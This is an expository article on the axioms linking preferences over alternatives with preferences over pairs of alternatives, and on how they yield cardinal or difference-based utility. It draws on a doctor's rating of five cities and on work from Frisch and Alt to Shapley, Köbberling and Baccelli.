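# Preferences over alternatives and preferences over pairs: the axioms that link them and the additive utility they yield

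## Two rankings and one scale

In decision theory and economics, a preference is a ranking. A person who prefers San Francisco to Boston ranks it higher, but the ranking doesn't show by how much. Utility theory assigns higher numbers to better alternatives, and for many purposes only the order of the numbers matters. Some familiar claims, however, compare differences between the numbers. The law of diminishing marginal utility, for instance, holds that each additional unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. To provide a basis for such comparisons, theorists since the 1920s have assumed that people can also rank pairs of alternatives, by judging that getting x instead of y is a bigger improvement than getting z instead of w. The theory consists of axioms that make the two rankings consistent with each other and theorems that derive a single utility scale from them.

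Let X be the set of alternatives, which may be cities, jobs, baskets of goods or anything else a person can compare. Simple preference (≽) ranks single alternatives, so x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y. If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, the person strictly prefers x; if both hold, the person is indifferent, written x ~ y. Pair preference (≽*, where the star marks pairs) ranks ordered pairs, so (x,y) ≽* (z,w) means that having x instead of y is at least as great an improvement as having z instead of w. On the ordinary reading, the pair (x,y) means that the person gets x and would otherwise have y, not that the person gets both. Theorists have also read pairs as trades or gambles, which raises separate problems. They usually assume that both rankings are complete, so that any two items can be compared, and transitive, so that if a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high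 as c, then a ranks at least as high as c.

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, borrow an example from a textbook by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. A new doctor has offers of assistant professorships in five cities and considers location alone. An analyst asks her to rank the cities and then give each a number, with 100 for the best and 0 for the worst. Her numbers are in the second column below, and the other two columns are transformations of them.

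| City | Doctor's value | Value squared | 1.8 × value + 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 100 | 10,000 | 212 |
| Boston | 60 | 3,600 | 140 |
| Los Angeles | 40 | 1,600 | 104 |
| Chicago | 15 | 225 | 59 |
| Ann Arbor | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Moving from Boston to San Francisco is worth 40 to her and moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago only 15, so she ranks (San Francisco, Boston) above (Chicago, Ann Arbor). The five cities form 25 ordered pairs, including five that pair a city with itself and have a difference of zero. The ranking also covers losses, where "greater improvement" means the smaller loss. Getting Chicago instead of Los Angeles is worth −25 and getting Boston instead of San Francisco −40, so she ranks (Chicago, Los Angeles) above (Boston, San Francisco). Some pairs tie, such as (San Francisco, Boston) and (Los Angeles, Ann Arbor), which both have a difference of 40.

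### Which numbers carry the ranking of pairs

A function u represents simple preference if x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). It is a difference representation of pair preference if (x,y) ≽* (z,w) holds exactly when u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w). The doctor's values do both jobs. (Smith and Dyer call such a function a measurable value function; other authors write "measurable utility", and the word has nothing to do with measure theory.)

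Squaring the values keeps the five cities in the same order, so the squares represent simple preference as well as the originals do, but it changes the order of the differences between cities. On the doctor's own numbers, getting Los Angeles instead of Chicago is a bigger improvement (25) than getting Boston instead of Los Angeles (20). After squaring, the first difference is 1,375 and the second is 2,000, so the second is now bigger. Two differences that were both 40 also become unequal, at 6,400 and 1,600.

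An ordinal scale preserves only order, so any increasing transformation of it serves equally well. Utility for simple preference alone is ordinal, and the size of a difference between two such utilities has no meaning, because choosing another transformation can make the gap between Boston and Los Angeles larger or smaller than the gap between Los Angeles and Chicago. An interval scale is fixed except for its zero and its unit, and economists call utility on such a scale cardinal. The permitted changes are the positive linear transformations, which replace u by αu + β with α greater than zero. These preserve the order of differences, because β cancels to leave α[u(x) − u(y)], and multiplying every difference by the same positive number cannot reorder them.

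The last column of the table applies one such transformation, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The difference between Los Angeles and Chicago becomes 45 and the difference between Boston and Los Angeles becomes 36, so their order is unchanged. Ratios of differences also stay the same. The difference between San Francisco and Boston is twice that between Boston and Los Angeles in both columns. But ratios of the values themselves change. Boston's value is four times Chicago's in the second column and about 2.4 times in the last, so it doesn't follow that the doctor finds Boston four times as good.

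With enough alternatives, only positive linear transformations preserve both rankings, as Smith and Dyer write, but their claim is slightly too strong for five cities. If Chicago's value rises from 15 to 16 and the other four values stay the same, the difference between Los Angeles and Chicago falls to 24, the difference between Chicago and Ann Arbor rises to 16, and no pair overtakes another. No linear transformation can change one city's value and leave the other four unchanged. Basu (1982) showed in *Determinateness of the Utility Function* that an ability to compare differences does not always yield an interval scale, but it does if utility is continuous and the alternatives form a connected space, roughly a space in one piece. On a continuous range, an analyst can keep asking for the midvalue, the level that splits a range into two equal improvements. If the ends have the values 0 and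 1, the midvalue gets 0.5, the midvalues of the two halves get 0.25 and 0.75, and each further question leaves less room to change the numbers.

### Two meanings of "additive"

The literature uses the word "additive" for two properties, and mixing them up is easy. One concerns differences along a chain:

u(x) − u(z) = [u(x) − u(y)] + [u(y) − u(z)].

For the doctor, the improvement from Ann Arbor to San Francisco is 100, the sum of the four steps through Chicago, Los Angeles and Boston (15 + 25 + 20 + 40). The steps add up to the total for any numbers assigned to the cities, including the squared ones (225 + 1,375 + 2,000 + 6,400 = 10,000). The sum is a claim about the doctor only if the differences represent her pair preference, and axioms are needed to ensure that they do.

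The other property is that the utility of one alternative is itself a sum, with one term for each of its attributes: v(x) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ). For example, a city's value might be the sum of its scores for climate, culture and being near family. In a variant, there is one term for each item that a person owns.

Differences in value can add along every chain even when the value cannot be written as a sum over attributes. Smith and Dyer describe a person who values a life by q × √l × u(c), where q is quality of health from 0 (comparable to death) to 1 (perfect health), l is the number of years and c is yearly consumption. They assume that differences in this value represent the person's pair preference. If consumption is fixed at a level where u(c) equals 1, raising q from 0.5 to 1 adds 1 to the value of a 4-year life and 2.5 to the value of a 25-year life. If the value were a sum over attributes,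 the same gain in health would add the same amount to both.

A function that is additive across attributes can also rank lives correctly but rank pairs incorrectly. Taking the logarithm of the product gives the sum ln q + ½ ln l + ln u(c), which ranks lives exactly as before (leaving out lives of zero years). So the person's simple preference has an additive representation across attributes. But in the logarithmic version the gain in health is worth ln 2, about 0.69, whether the life is short or long, and this person thinks it is worth more in the long one.

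Specialists get confused about this too. Smith and Dyer's paper grew out of an argument between them over a study by Parnell and colleagues, who had built an additive value function with 134 attributes to compare 43 system concepts for the US Air Force. Dyer had called the function measurable. Smith objected that Parnell and colleagues never mentioned measurability, and that assumptions about simple preference were enough to make a value function additive. Dyer agreed that those assumptions were enough for an additive function to exist, but pointed out that analysts who assess each attribute without explicit trade-offs against another tacitly rely on strength of preference.

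### From Frisch to Shapley

By the early twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto had persuaded many economists that the theory of demand needed only the order of preferences. Pareto also started a discussion about whether people can rank transitions from one combination of goods to another, and Moscati's *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* traces the modern notion of cardinal utility to that discussion. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch gave the first axioms in *Sur un problème d’économie pure* (1926), which considers small changes to the goods a consumer holds (the consumer's position). Some of the axioms cover choices between changes from the same position, such as a little more bread or a little more wine given today's holdings. These choices determine only the ratios of marginal utilities at that position. Other axioms cover choices between changes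 from different positions, such as more bread on a day of scarcity or more wine on a day of plenty. With both sets of axioms, one unit of measurement serves for every position, and Frisch held that utility becomes a quantity only then. The unit applies to one person only. Frisch doubted that any objective fact could fix a common unit for different people, just as no such fact can rule out that one person experiences as red what another experiences as green. The paper appeared in French in a Norwegian mathematical series, and Bjerkholt and Dupont's *Ragnar Frisch’s Axiomatic Approach in Econometrics* reports that hardly anyone discussed its axioms before the Second World War.

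In 1934 Oskar Lange gave the two relations the form that later authors kept, with one ranking of alternatives and one ranking of changes between them, including finite changes. *On the notion of measurable utility* (Caldini, 2020) restates Lange's theorem as saying that if some differentiable utility function represents both rankings, then only its positive linear transformations also do so. Basu adds that the argument works in the framework of the 1930s because of an implicit assumption about the domain. The theorem establishes uniqueness, but Lange only sketched an argument for existence, and E. H. Phelps Brown objected that the sketch tacitly assumed the rankings had properties of numbers. Franz Alt fully agreed with the objection. In *Über die Meßbarkeit des Nutzens* (1936), Alt gave seven conditions, including an explicit link between the two rankings, that are necessary and sufficient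 for a continuous utility function whose differences represent the ranking of changes. Alt did not claim that people satisfy these conditions. Acts of exchange can reveal preferences between alternatives, but Alt considered it the central open question whether a ranking of changes could be derived from experience, and expected a favourable answer before long.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes and his doctoral student Muriel Winet probably did not know Alt's paper, which was in German. In *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, Suppes and Winet (1955) moved from baskets of goods to any set of alternatives, including experiences and decisions, and gave eleven axioms for an interval scale. One axiom requires a midpoint between any two alternatives. The doctor's five cities fail it because no city sits at 50, halfway between Boston and Los Angeles. Their comparison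 of pairs also ignores direction, so San Francisco for Boston and Boston for San Francisco count as the same difference, 40, and simple preference has to supply the sign. Pair preference as defined above gives 40 to one and −40 to the other. Both senses of "additive" appear in their paper, since u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w) rearranges into u(x) + u(w) ≥ u(z) + u(y), which looks like a comparison of two small collections of goods. They note that this reading assumes the goods neither complement nor compete with each other. They saw "little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection" as evidence in fields such as welfare economics.

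Twenty years later, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley needed far fewer axioms because he assumed more about the alternatives. Shapley (1975), in *Cardinal utility from intensity comparisons*, took them to fill an interval of the real line, with larger numbers always better. Three axioms on a complete and transitive ranking of pairs are then enough: the linking axiom, by which pairs with the same second member rank as their first members do; a continuity condition; and crossover, by which (x,y) and (z,w) tie exactly when (x,z) and (y,w) tie. In the doctor's numbers, for example, San Francisco over Boston ties with Los Angeles over Ann Arbor at 40, and San Francisco over Los Angeles ties with Boston over Ann Arbor at 60. Hosoya (2021), in *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory*, finds Alt's conditions too numerous and hard to interpret, prefers Shapley's three, and extends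 them from the line to wider spaces that include baskets of several goods. Hosoya also defines simple preference from the ranking of pairs instead of assuming it separately: x ≽ y means that (x,y) ranks at least as high as (y,y), the pair in which nothing changes. This definition is sensible only if the ranking of x and y does not depend on which alternative is the second member of both pairs.

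## Pairs that share a member

If the doctor prefers Boston to Chicago, she should also find that getting Boston instead of Ann Arbor is a bigger improvement than getting Chicago instead of Ann Arbor. The linking axiom generalizes this. For all alternatives x, y and z,

(x,z) ≽* (y,z) exactly when x ≽ y.

Its mirror image covers pairs that share their first member:

(z,x) ≽* (z,y) exactly when y ≽ x.

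The order of x and y is reversed in the mirror image because getting z is a bigger improvement when the person would otherwise have something worse. The table below gives the doctor's difference for each of the 25 pairs, with rows for the city she gets and columns for the city she would otherwise have.

| | San Francisco | Boston | Los Angeles | Chicago | Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **San Francisco** | 0 | 40 | 60 | 85 | 100 |
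| **Boston** | −40 | 0 | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| **Los Angeles** | −60 | −20 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| **Chicago** | −85 | −45 | −25 | 0 | 15 |
| **Ann Arbor** | −100 | −60 | −40 | −15 | 0 |

The numbers fall from top to bottom in every column, as the linking axiom requires, and rise from left to right in every row, as its mirror image requires. But any five numbers in the same order, including the squares of her values, would pass both tests, because subtracting the same number from every entry in a column can't reorder the column. So the axiom is much too weak to yield a difference representation by itself.

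Reversal connects the two halves of the table, above and below the diagonal of zeros. If (x,y) ≽* (z,w), then (w,z) ≽* (y,x). San Francisco instead of Boston (40) ranks above Chicago instead of Ann Arbor (15), so Ann Arbor instead of Chicago (−15) must rank above Boston instead of San Francisco (−40). Undoing the bigger improvement is the bigger loss. Reversal allows a strong dislike of losses. If the doctor felt every loss twice as keenly, the two losses would become −30 and −80, and their order would stay the same. Reversal fails only if her losses, ordered by size, come in a different order from the gains they undo.

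With reversal, the mirror image follows from the linking axiom in one step, since (x,z) ≽* (y,z) becomes (z,y) ≽* (z,x). Shapley's three axioms do not include reversal, but Caldini proves the mirror image from them. Suppose it fails, so that y is better than x and (z,y) ≽* (z,x), and take the case where z is worse than y. Because the alternatives form a continuous range, there is some w, no better than x and no worse than z, for which (w,x) ties with (z,y). By crossover, (w,z) then ties with (x,y), which is impossible because (x,y) is a loss and (w,z) is not. The case where z is at least as good as y works the same way.

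The proof needs a suitable w, and a short list of alternatives may not contain one. Consider someone who ranks San Francisco above Boston and Boston above Los Angeles, and who ranks pairs by these numbers:

| | San Francisco | Boston | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **San Francisco** | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Boston** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Los Angeles** | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The numbers in every column decrease, so the linking axiom holds. Crossover also holds, because the only ties are between the zeros. But this person thinks San Francisco is a bigger improvement on Boston than on Los Angeles, even though Los Angeles is the worse city. So when there are few alternatives, a theorist who wants the mirror image has to assume either it or reversal.

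### Three ways to connect the rankings

Shapley and Caldini take both rankings as given and impose the linking axiom on them. The person says which city she prefers and which improvement is bigger, and the axiom is a substantive claim that these answers agree.

Other theorists start with the ranking of pairs alone and use it to define preference over alternatives. Hosoya's definition compares (x,y) with (y,y). *Ordinal Utility Differences* (Baccelli 2023) defines x ≽ y as (x,y) ≽* (y,x), which means that getting x instead of y ranks at least as high as getting y instead of x. The two definitions agree if the ranking of pairs is complete and transitive and satisfies reversal.

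Hosoya's definition gives the linking axiom only when z is y. Extending it to every z requires separability, the assumption that if (x,z) ≽* (y,z) holds for one second member z, it holds for all of them. If x ≽ y, then (x,y) ≽* (y,y) by definition, and separability lets us replace the shared second member y with any z. Conversely, if (x,z) ≽* (y,z) for some z, we can replace z with y and recover x ≽ y. So when simple preference is defined this way, the linking axiom and separability are equivalent. Hosoya assumes the axiom directly, calling it "consistency", and warns that the difference between "there exists" a z and "for every" z may cause confusion.

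Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, also derives utility from the ranking of pairs. In Baccelli's statement of the theorem, the conditions are separability, concatenation, neutrality (all pairs in which nothing changes tie) and an Archimedean condition, which rules out endless sequences of equal steps between two fixed alternatives. The theorem also assumes a form of solvability. The linking axiom follows from these assumptions, so it isn't listed separately. Separability is also redundant if concatenation holds in full. If (x,z) ≽* (y,z), then because (z,w) ranks as high as itself, placing the pairs end to end yields (x,w) ≽* (y,w). Köbberling's own theorem is stronger than Baccelli's version because it assumes some of the conditions only for ties.

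Without separability, a ranking of pairs may not yield a ranking of alternatives. Suppose someone assigns 1 to each of three exchanges: San Francisco instead of Boston, Boston instead of Los Angeles, and Los Angeles instead of San Francisco. They assign −1 to the opposite exchanges and 0 to no change. Any assignment of numbers to pairs gives a complete and transitive ranking of the pairs, and this one also satisfies reversal and neutrality. Yet under either definition the person prefers San Francisco to Boston, Boston to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to San Francisco. Separability fails because San Francisco ranks above Boston when the second member of the pair is Boston but below Boston when the second member is Los Angeles.

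Hosoya's proof uses the axiom to show that ≽ is transitive. If x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then (x,z) ≽* (y,z) and (y,z) ≽* (z,z). Since the ranking of pairs is transitive, (x,z) ≽* (z,z), which means x ≽ z.

A less artificial failure can occur if the second member is the city where a person lives now. Living in Los Angeles, she owns a car and would rather move to Ann Arbor than to Chicago. Living in Boston, she has no car and would rather move to Chicago. Both preferences are sensible, but no single ranking of cities is consistent with both. Separability is easier to accept on the ordinary reading, where the second member is only what she would get otherwise and has not had time to change her needs.

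Dyer and Sarin use a more limited condition, difference consistency, in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (1979). As Smith and Dyer state it, if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then (x,z) ≽* (y,z). Simple preferences therefore imply preferences over pairs, but the condition doesn't state the reverse, and it applies only where neither pair is a loss. With five cities, there are ten ways to choose two to compare and five possible second members, so the linking axiom applies to 50 comparisons. Difference consistency applies to the 20 in which the second member is the worse of the two cities or worse than both. The other 30 are split evenly among those in which the second member is the better of the two, lies between them, or is better than both.

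If the person is indifferent between x and y, and z is no better than either, the condition applies in both directions, so (x,z) and (y,z) must tie. But it also allows them to tie when she strictly prefers x to y, which the linking axiom rules out. Smith and Dyer's verbal explanation is stronger, since they describe getting x instead of z as the bigger improvement. Even with reversal added, the condition leaves much about losses undetermined. Suppose the three improvements in the small table above keep their values (3, 2 and 1) and each opposite exchange gets the same number with a minus sign. Reversal and difference consistency both hold, but San Francisco is still a bigger improvement on Boston than on Los Angeles. Smith and Dyer call difference consistency a basic requirement and use it together with stronger conditions on attributes, including difference independence. They add that it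 holds by construction if an analyst measures improvements by willingness to pay, because the same sums of money then rank both the alternatives and the pairs.

### What a simple ranking settles about pairs

Baccelli shows that an ordinal ranking settles some comparisons of utility differences, although economists often say that these differences mean nothing when utility is ordinal. If a ≻ b ≻ c, then every utility function that represents the ranking gives c a lower number than b, so u(a) − u(c) is greater than u(a) − u(b). The pair (a,c) must therefore rank above (a,b), and it must rank above (b,c) for a similar reason. But (a,b) and (b,c) stay unranked, because u(a) − u(b) is larger under some of these utility functions and u(b) − u(c) is larger under others. Anyone who ranks the five cities as the doctor does must find San Francisco a bigger improvement on Los Angeles than on Boston.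 The ranking doesn't settle whether the step from Los Angeles to Boston is bigger than the step from Boston to San Francisco.

Under a simple preference, (a,b) ranks at least as high as (c,d) in two situations. In the first, (a,b) is not a loss and (c,d) is not a gain. In the second, a is at least as good as c, and b is no better than d. The second follows from the linking axiom and its mirror image, since (a,b) ≽* (c,b) by the axiom and (c,b) ≽* (c,d) by the mirror image. Neutrality covers comparisons of gains with losses. Baccelli's ranking therefore contains exactly the comparisons that these conditions and transitivity force.

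Baccelli checks all 24 strict orders of four alternatives and finds that the pairs (a,b) and (c,d) stay unranked in eight of them.

| Position of the two pairs | Orders | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gain and one loss | 12 | a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c | The gain ranks higher |
| One lies inside the other | 4 | a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ b | The wider gain or narrower loss ranks higher |
| They overlap | 4 | a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d | Unranked |
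| One lies wholly above the other | 4 | a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d | Unranked |

The five cities form ten improvements, which can be compared with each other in 45 ways. The doctor's ranking of the cities settles 25 of these comparisons and leaves 20 open. One of the open ones is San Francisco instead of Boston against Chicago instead of Ann Arbor, so when she tells the analyst that the first improvement is bigger, he learns something he could not have inferred from her ranking.

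The induced ranking of pairs satisfies reversal, neutrality, separability and concatenation, and lacks only completeness and solvability. Baccelli concludes that completeness is the one additional assumption that marks the move from ordinal to cardinal utility. This is partly a reply to Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1938 that there was "absolutely no a priori reason" for preferences to obey concatenation. The reply counts against the idea that concatenation is foreign to ordinal preference, but it doesn't show that a person who fills in the 20 open comparisons will respect concatenation. Someone could judge each of the top two steps between cities bigger than each of the bottom two, and still judge San Francisco instead of Los Angeles a smaller improvement than Los Angeles instead of Ann Arbor. The linking axiom permits these judgments even though they violate concatenation, so Samuelson's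 objection still partly holds.

Baccelli traces the induced ranking to two works on social choice from the 1970s. Blau used a version of it in response to Amartya Sen's theorem that respect for private decisions can conflict with preferences that everyone shares. Blau wanted to exclude cases in which each of two people feels more strongly about the other's private decision than about their own. He counted one preference as stronger than another if the two alternatives in the first enclose those in the second in the person's ranking. He insisted that this involved no measurement of intensity. Mayston applied a similar idea to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. One of Arrow's conditions makes the social ranking of two alternatives depend only on how individuals rank those two. Enclosure requires at least three alternatives, so the condition excludes information about intensity that ordinal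 rankings contain.

### Small differences and distant alternatives

The linking axiom assumes that people notice a small difference between x and y just as well when both are far from z. Research on perception gives some reason to doubt this. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber studied the smallest changes people can detect in heat, weight and pitch. According to Weber's law, as Caldini reports it, the increase needed for a noticeable change is a constant proportion of the original stimulus. Weber studied sensation, not preference, but suppose the doctor judges improvements in a similar way. She notices any improvement over no change, but she notices that one improvement is bigger than another only if it is at least 10 percent bigger.

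If we add Denver to her list with a value of 58, just below Boston's 60, she prefers Boston when she compares the two directly. With Los Angeles as the second member of each pair, the improvements are 20 and 18, and she notices the 11 percent difference. With Ann Arbor as the second member, they are 60 and 58, and she does not notice the difference of about 3 percent. So (Boston, Ann Arbor) and (Denver, Ann Arbor) tie, although she is not indifferent between Boston and Denver. Separability also fails, because the tie disappears when Los Angeles replaces Ann Arbor.

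Only one direction of the axiom still holds. If x ≽ y, then (x,z) ≽* (y,z), provided that we read ≽* as "not noticeably smaller". The converse fails because (Denver, Ann Arbor) is not noticeably smaller than (Boston, Ann Arbor), yet she doesn't find Denver at least as good as Boston. In terms of strict preference, if she notices that (x,z) is bigger than (y,z), she prefers x to y, but she can prefer x to y without noticing any difference between the pairs.

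Indifference can also fail to be transitive. Suppose four cities have the values 60, 58, 56 and 54. As improvements on Ann Arbor, each ties with the next, but the first is noticeably bigger than the last. In the survey *Utility Theory*, Fishburn (1968) notes that Armstrong and Luce had already developed theories in which indifference need not be transitive. A theory of inexact judgments of pairs can also allow this by taking only the strict comparison as basic and defining simple preference from it. If the person judges (x,y) to be bigger than (z,w), then u(x) − u(y) must be greater than u(z) − u(w), but a greater difference in utility need not produce such a judgment. The doctor's values in the example meet this condition.

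Such a theory also has to choose between the two phrases in Hosoya's warning. If x ≻ y means that (x,z) is noticeably bigger than (y,z) for at least one z, the doctor prefers Boston to Denver, because the difference is noticeable when z is Los Angeles. If x ≻ y requires this for every z, she doesn't, because the difference isn't noticeable when z is Ann Arbor. The two definitions are equivalent under the full linking axiom. When discrimination is limited, "at least one" is the better choice because it keeps preferences that would go undetected with a distant second member.

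The problem affects a common way of rating alternatives, in which an analyst gives the worst city a 0 and asks for numbers for the rest. Each number then measures an improvement on the worst city, which is a distant point of comparison for the better cities. Someone who starts with the numbers may therefore give Boston and Denver the same rating. The analyst in the doctor's case asked her to rank the cities first, which would have revealed her preference between the two.

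How much the objection matters depends on what the axiom is for. Fishburn distinguishes theories that predict choices from theories that advise people how to make them. As a prediction about judgments of pairs, the full axiom is wrong for anyone with a threshold like the doctor's. It holds up much better as advice, because once she knows that she prefers Boston to Denver, she has good reason to count Boston as the slightly bigger improvement on Ann Arbor, even though she can't see the difference when comparing the pairs. But she can use the axiom to correct her judgment only where a simple preference settles the comparison. For two steps that lie one above the other, such as Los Angeles to Boston and Boston to San Francisco, she can rely only on her judgment of the pairs themselves.

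## Pairs placed end to end: how differences come to add

A ranking of pairs can satisfy the linking axiom and reversal and still have no difference representation. Let the alternatives be the numbers from 0 to 1, with larger numbers better. They could stand for the share of the week that an employee may work from home. Suppose she ranks pairs by an intensity D, where

D(x,y) = (x − y)(1 + xy).

The factor x − y is the ordinary difference, and 1 + xy makes a difference count for more when both numbers are high. Exchanging x and y changes only the sign of D, so reversal holds. The linking axiom holds too, because D(x,z) increases with x whatever z is. (Its slope is 1 − z² + 2xz, which is zero only when x = 0 and z = 1, and positive everywhere else.)

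Having 0.75 instead of 0 ties with having 1 instead of 0.5, since D is 0.75 for both pairs. Both improvements include the stretch from 0.5 to 0.75. If differences on some utility scale represented her ranking, removing this stretch from each would leave equal remainders, so 0.5 instead of 0 would tie with 1 instead of 0.75. But D(0.5, 0) is 0.5 and D(1, 0.75) is only 0.4375. The example also violates crossover, because the tie between (0.75, 0) and (1, 0.5) requires a tie between (0.75, 1) and (0, 0.5), but D is −0.4375 for the first pair and −0.5 for the second.

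D also fails to add along chains. Going from 0 to 0.5 counts for 0.5 and going from 0.5 to 1 counts for 0.75, but going from 0 to 1 counts for 1, not 1.25. This failure alone would not rule out a difference representation, because other numbers might represent the same ranking of pairs and add correctly. Suppose a colleague's feeling of improvement is the square root of a utility difference. Two steps of 1 then feel like 1 each, but together they feel like about 1.4. The colleague still ranks pairs by utility differences, and squaring the feelings recovers those differences. No rescaling can do the same for D, because new numbers for the same ranking must keep every tie, and the tie above rules out a difference representation.

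The linking axiom and reversal do supply some structure. Baccelli cites a theorem by Gerasimou for finite sets. If a complete and transitive ranking of pairs satisfies reversal and separability, intensities can represent it so that two successive gains together count for at least as much as the larger of them. D has this property, which requires the improvement from 0 to 1 to count for at least 0.75. A further axiom is needed to make successive gains add.

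### Concatenation and crossover

Concatenation compares two chains, one from c through b to a and the other from c′ through b′ to a′. If (a,b) ≽* (a′,b′) and (b,c) ≽* (b′,c′), then (a,c) ≽* (a′,c′). The model is length. If each of two rods is at least as long as its counterpart, then the two rods laid end to end are at least as long as the two counterparts. The employee violates this condition:

| Chain | Lower step | Upper step | Whole |
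|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.36 to 0.72 | 0.360 | 0.453 | 0.720 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 to 1 | 0.344 | 0.438 | 0.750 |

Both steps are bigger in the chain that starts at 0, but the whole is smaller.

Crossover applies only to ties between pairs, written ~*. It requires that (x,y) ~* (z,w) hold exactly when (x,z) ~* (y,w) does. Numerical differences always satisfy this, since x − y = z − w and x − z = y − w are the same equation rearranged, but a person's judgments might not, because the two ties involve different pairs. Three rules follow from crossover.

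- All pairs in which nothing changes tie. Since (x,y) ties with itself, crossover gives (x,x) ~* (y,y).
- Equal pairs stay equal when reversed. If (x,y) ~* (z,w), crossover gives (x,z) ~* (y,w). Read from right to left, this is (y,w) ~* (x,z), and crossover turns it into (y,x) ~* (w,z).
- Equal pairs placed end to end give equal pairs. If (a,b) ~* (a′,b′) and (b,c) ~* (b′,c′), crossover gives (a,a′) ~* (b,b′) and (b,b′) ~* (c,c′). By transitivity (a,a′) ~* (c,c′), and crossover turns this into (a,c) ~* (a′,c′).

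On a continuous range, a theorist need only assume the rule for equal pairs, because concatenation for unequal pairs follows from it. Suppose the step from c to b is at least as big as the step from c′ to b′, and the step from b to a is at least as big as the step from b′ to a′. We can lower a until the upper steps match, and raise c until the lower steps match. By the rule for equal pairs, the shortened chain as a whole ties with the chain from c′ to a′. By the linking axiom and its mirror image, the original chain is at least as big as the shortened one, and so at least as big as the chain from c′ to a′. It is strictly bigger if we had to move a or c.

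Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, also applies crossover to strict comparisons: if (z,w) ranks above (x,y), then (y,w) ranks above (x,z). The strict version and the version for ties together imply reversal in full, no matter how few alternatives there are.

Crossover also applies to a case that concatenation doesn't directly cover. Suppose (x,y) ties with (z,w). Going from w through z to y takes the step (z,w) and then (y,z). Going from z through y to x takes (y,z) and then (x,y), which ties with (z,w). The two routes consist of equal steps in opposite orders, and crossover requires them to tie as wholes. Concatenation matches lower steps with lower steps and upper steps with upper steps. Baccelli calls the condition that matches lower steps with upper steps "co-concatenation", and notes that a ranking of a short list can satisfy concatenation, reversal and separability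 but violate co-concatenation.

### What the theorems assume

Every theorem that derives a difference representation needs some condition of this kind. Alt's 1936 theorem already had one. In Caldini's summary, Alt combined completeness, transitivity and continuity with a form of additivity and an Archimedean condition. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) counts Alt's theorem among the first representation theorems, which derive numbers from the properties of a ranking.

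Suppes and Winet, whose comparison of pairs ignores direction, impose much the same conditions on the absolute differences |u(x) − u(y)|. Concatenation fails for absolute differences if a chain can double back. In the doctor's numbers, going from Boston to San Francisco and back takes two steps of 40 and ends with a difference of 0, while going from Ann Arbor through Chicago to Los Angeles takes smaller steps, of 15 and 25, and ends with a difference of 40. Suppes and Winet therefore restrict their additivity axiom to chains in which the middle alternative lies between the other two.

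On an interval of the real line, Shapley's three axioms (the linking axiom, crossover and continuity) yield a function u that represents both rankings and is unique except for its zero and unit. Continuity means that if (xₙ,yₙ) ≽* (zₙ,wₙ) for every n and the four sequences converge, the ranking also holds at their limits. Conversely, the differences of any continuous, increasing u satisfy all three axioms, so the axioms are also necessary for a continuous difference representation.

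Caldini proves the same result for any connected and separable space. A separable space has a countable set of members that come arbitrarily close to all the others. Baskets of several goods qualify if the amounts vary continuously. Caldini treats alternatives as a single point when the person is indifferent between them, and shows that these points behave like points on a line. Between any two there is another, and every set of points with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Shapley's construction then works almost unchanged.

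Köbberling's theorem requires no topology. As Baccelli states it, solvability means that if (a,b) ranks between (d,e) and (c,e), then some alternative f makes (f,e) tie with (a,b), and the same holds for second members. Given solvability, the theorem's other conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for a difference representation. Köbberling shows that all earlier derivations of cardinal utility follow as corollaries. Solvability can hold on a finite set of alternatives. Five salaries at equal distances in utility satisfy it, because the matching alternative is always one of the five. Baccelli is therefore mistaken in saying that solvability forces the set of alternatives to be uncountable.

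The two sets of axioms divide up the work as follows.

| What the proof needs | Shapley and Caldini | Köbberling |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and alternatives rank consistently | Linking axiom | Separability and neutrality |
| Equal steps add up to equal wholes | Crossover | Concatenation |
| Some alternative matches a given difference | Continuity on a range without gaps | Solvability |
| No endless run of equal steps fits between two alternatives | Continuity | Archimedean condition |

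The employee's ranking satisfies every condition in the table except crossover and concatenation, so the other conditions cannot replace them.

Fishburn describes another route, which borrows from the theory of alternatives with several attributes. It treats the two places in a pair as if they were two attributes. Axioms adapted from Gerard Debreu then yield two functions, u₁ and u₂, such that (x,y) ≽* (z,w) exactly when

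u₁(x) + u₂(y) ≥ u₁(z) + u₂(w).

By reversal, (w,z) ≽* (y,x) also holds, so

u₁(w) + u₂(z) ≥ u₁(y) + u₂(x).

Adding the two inequalities and setting u(x) = u₁(x) − u₂(x) gives u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w). This route replaces crossover with a cancellation condition on three comparisons at a time. If, across the three comparisons, the same alternatives fill the first places on both sides and the same alternatives fill the second places on both sides, then the comparisons cannot all favor the same side. The difference scale is derived from a sum over two attributes, which here are just the two places in a pair.

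### Building the scale from midpoints

Shapley and Caldini construct u by repeated bisection. Suppose someone is comparing jobs that pay between 40 and 120 thousand a year, and their utility is the square root of salary. An analyst who doesn't know this sets the zero and the unit by assigning 0 to a salary of 40 and 1 to a salary of 120. He then asks which salary splits the range into two equal improvements. The answer is about 74.6, because its square root, 8.64, is halfway between 6.32 and 10.95, the square roots of 40 and 120. He assigns 0.5 to this salary. About 56 splits the range from 40 to 74.6 into two equal improvements, so it gets 0.25.

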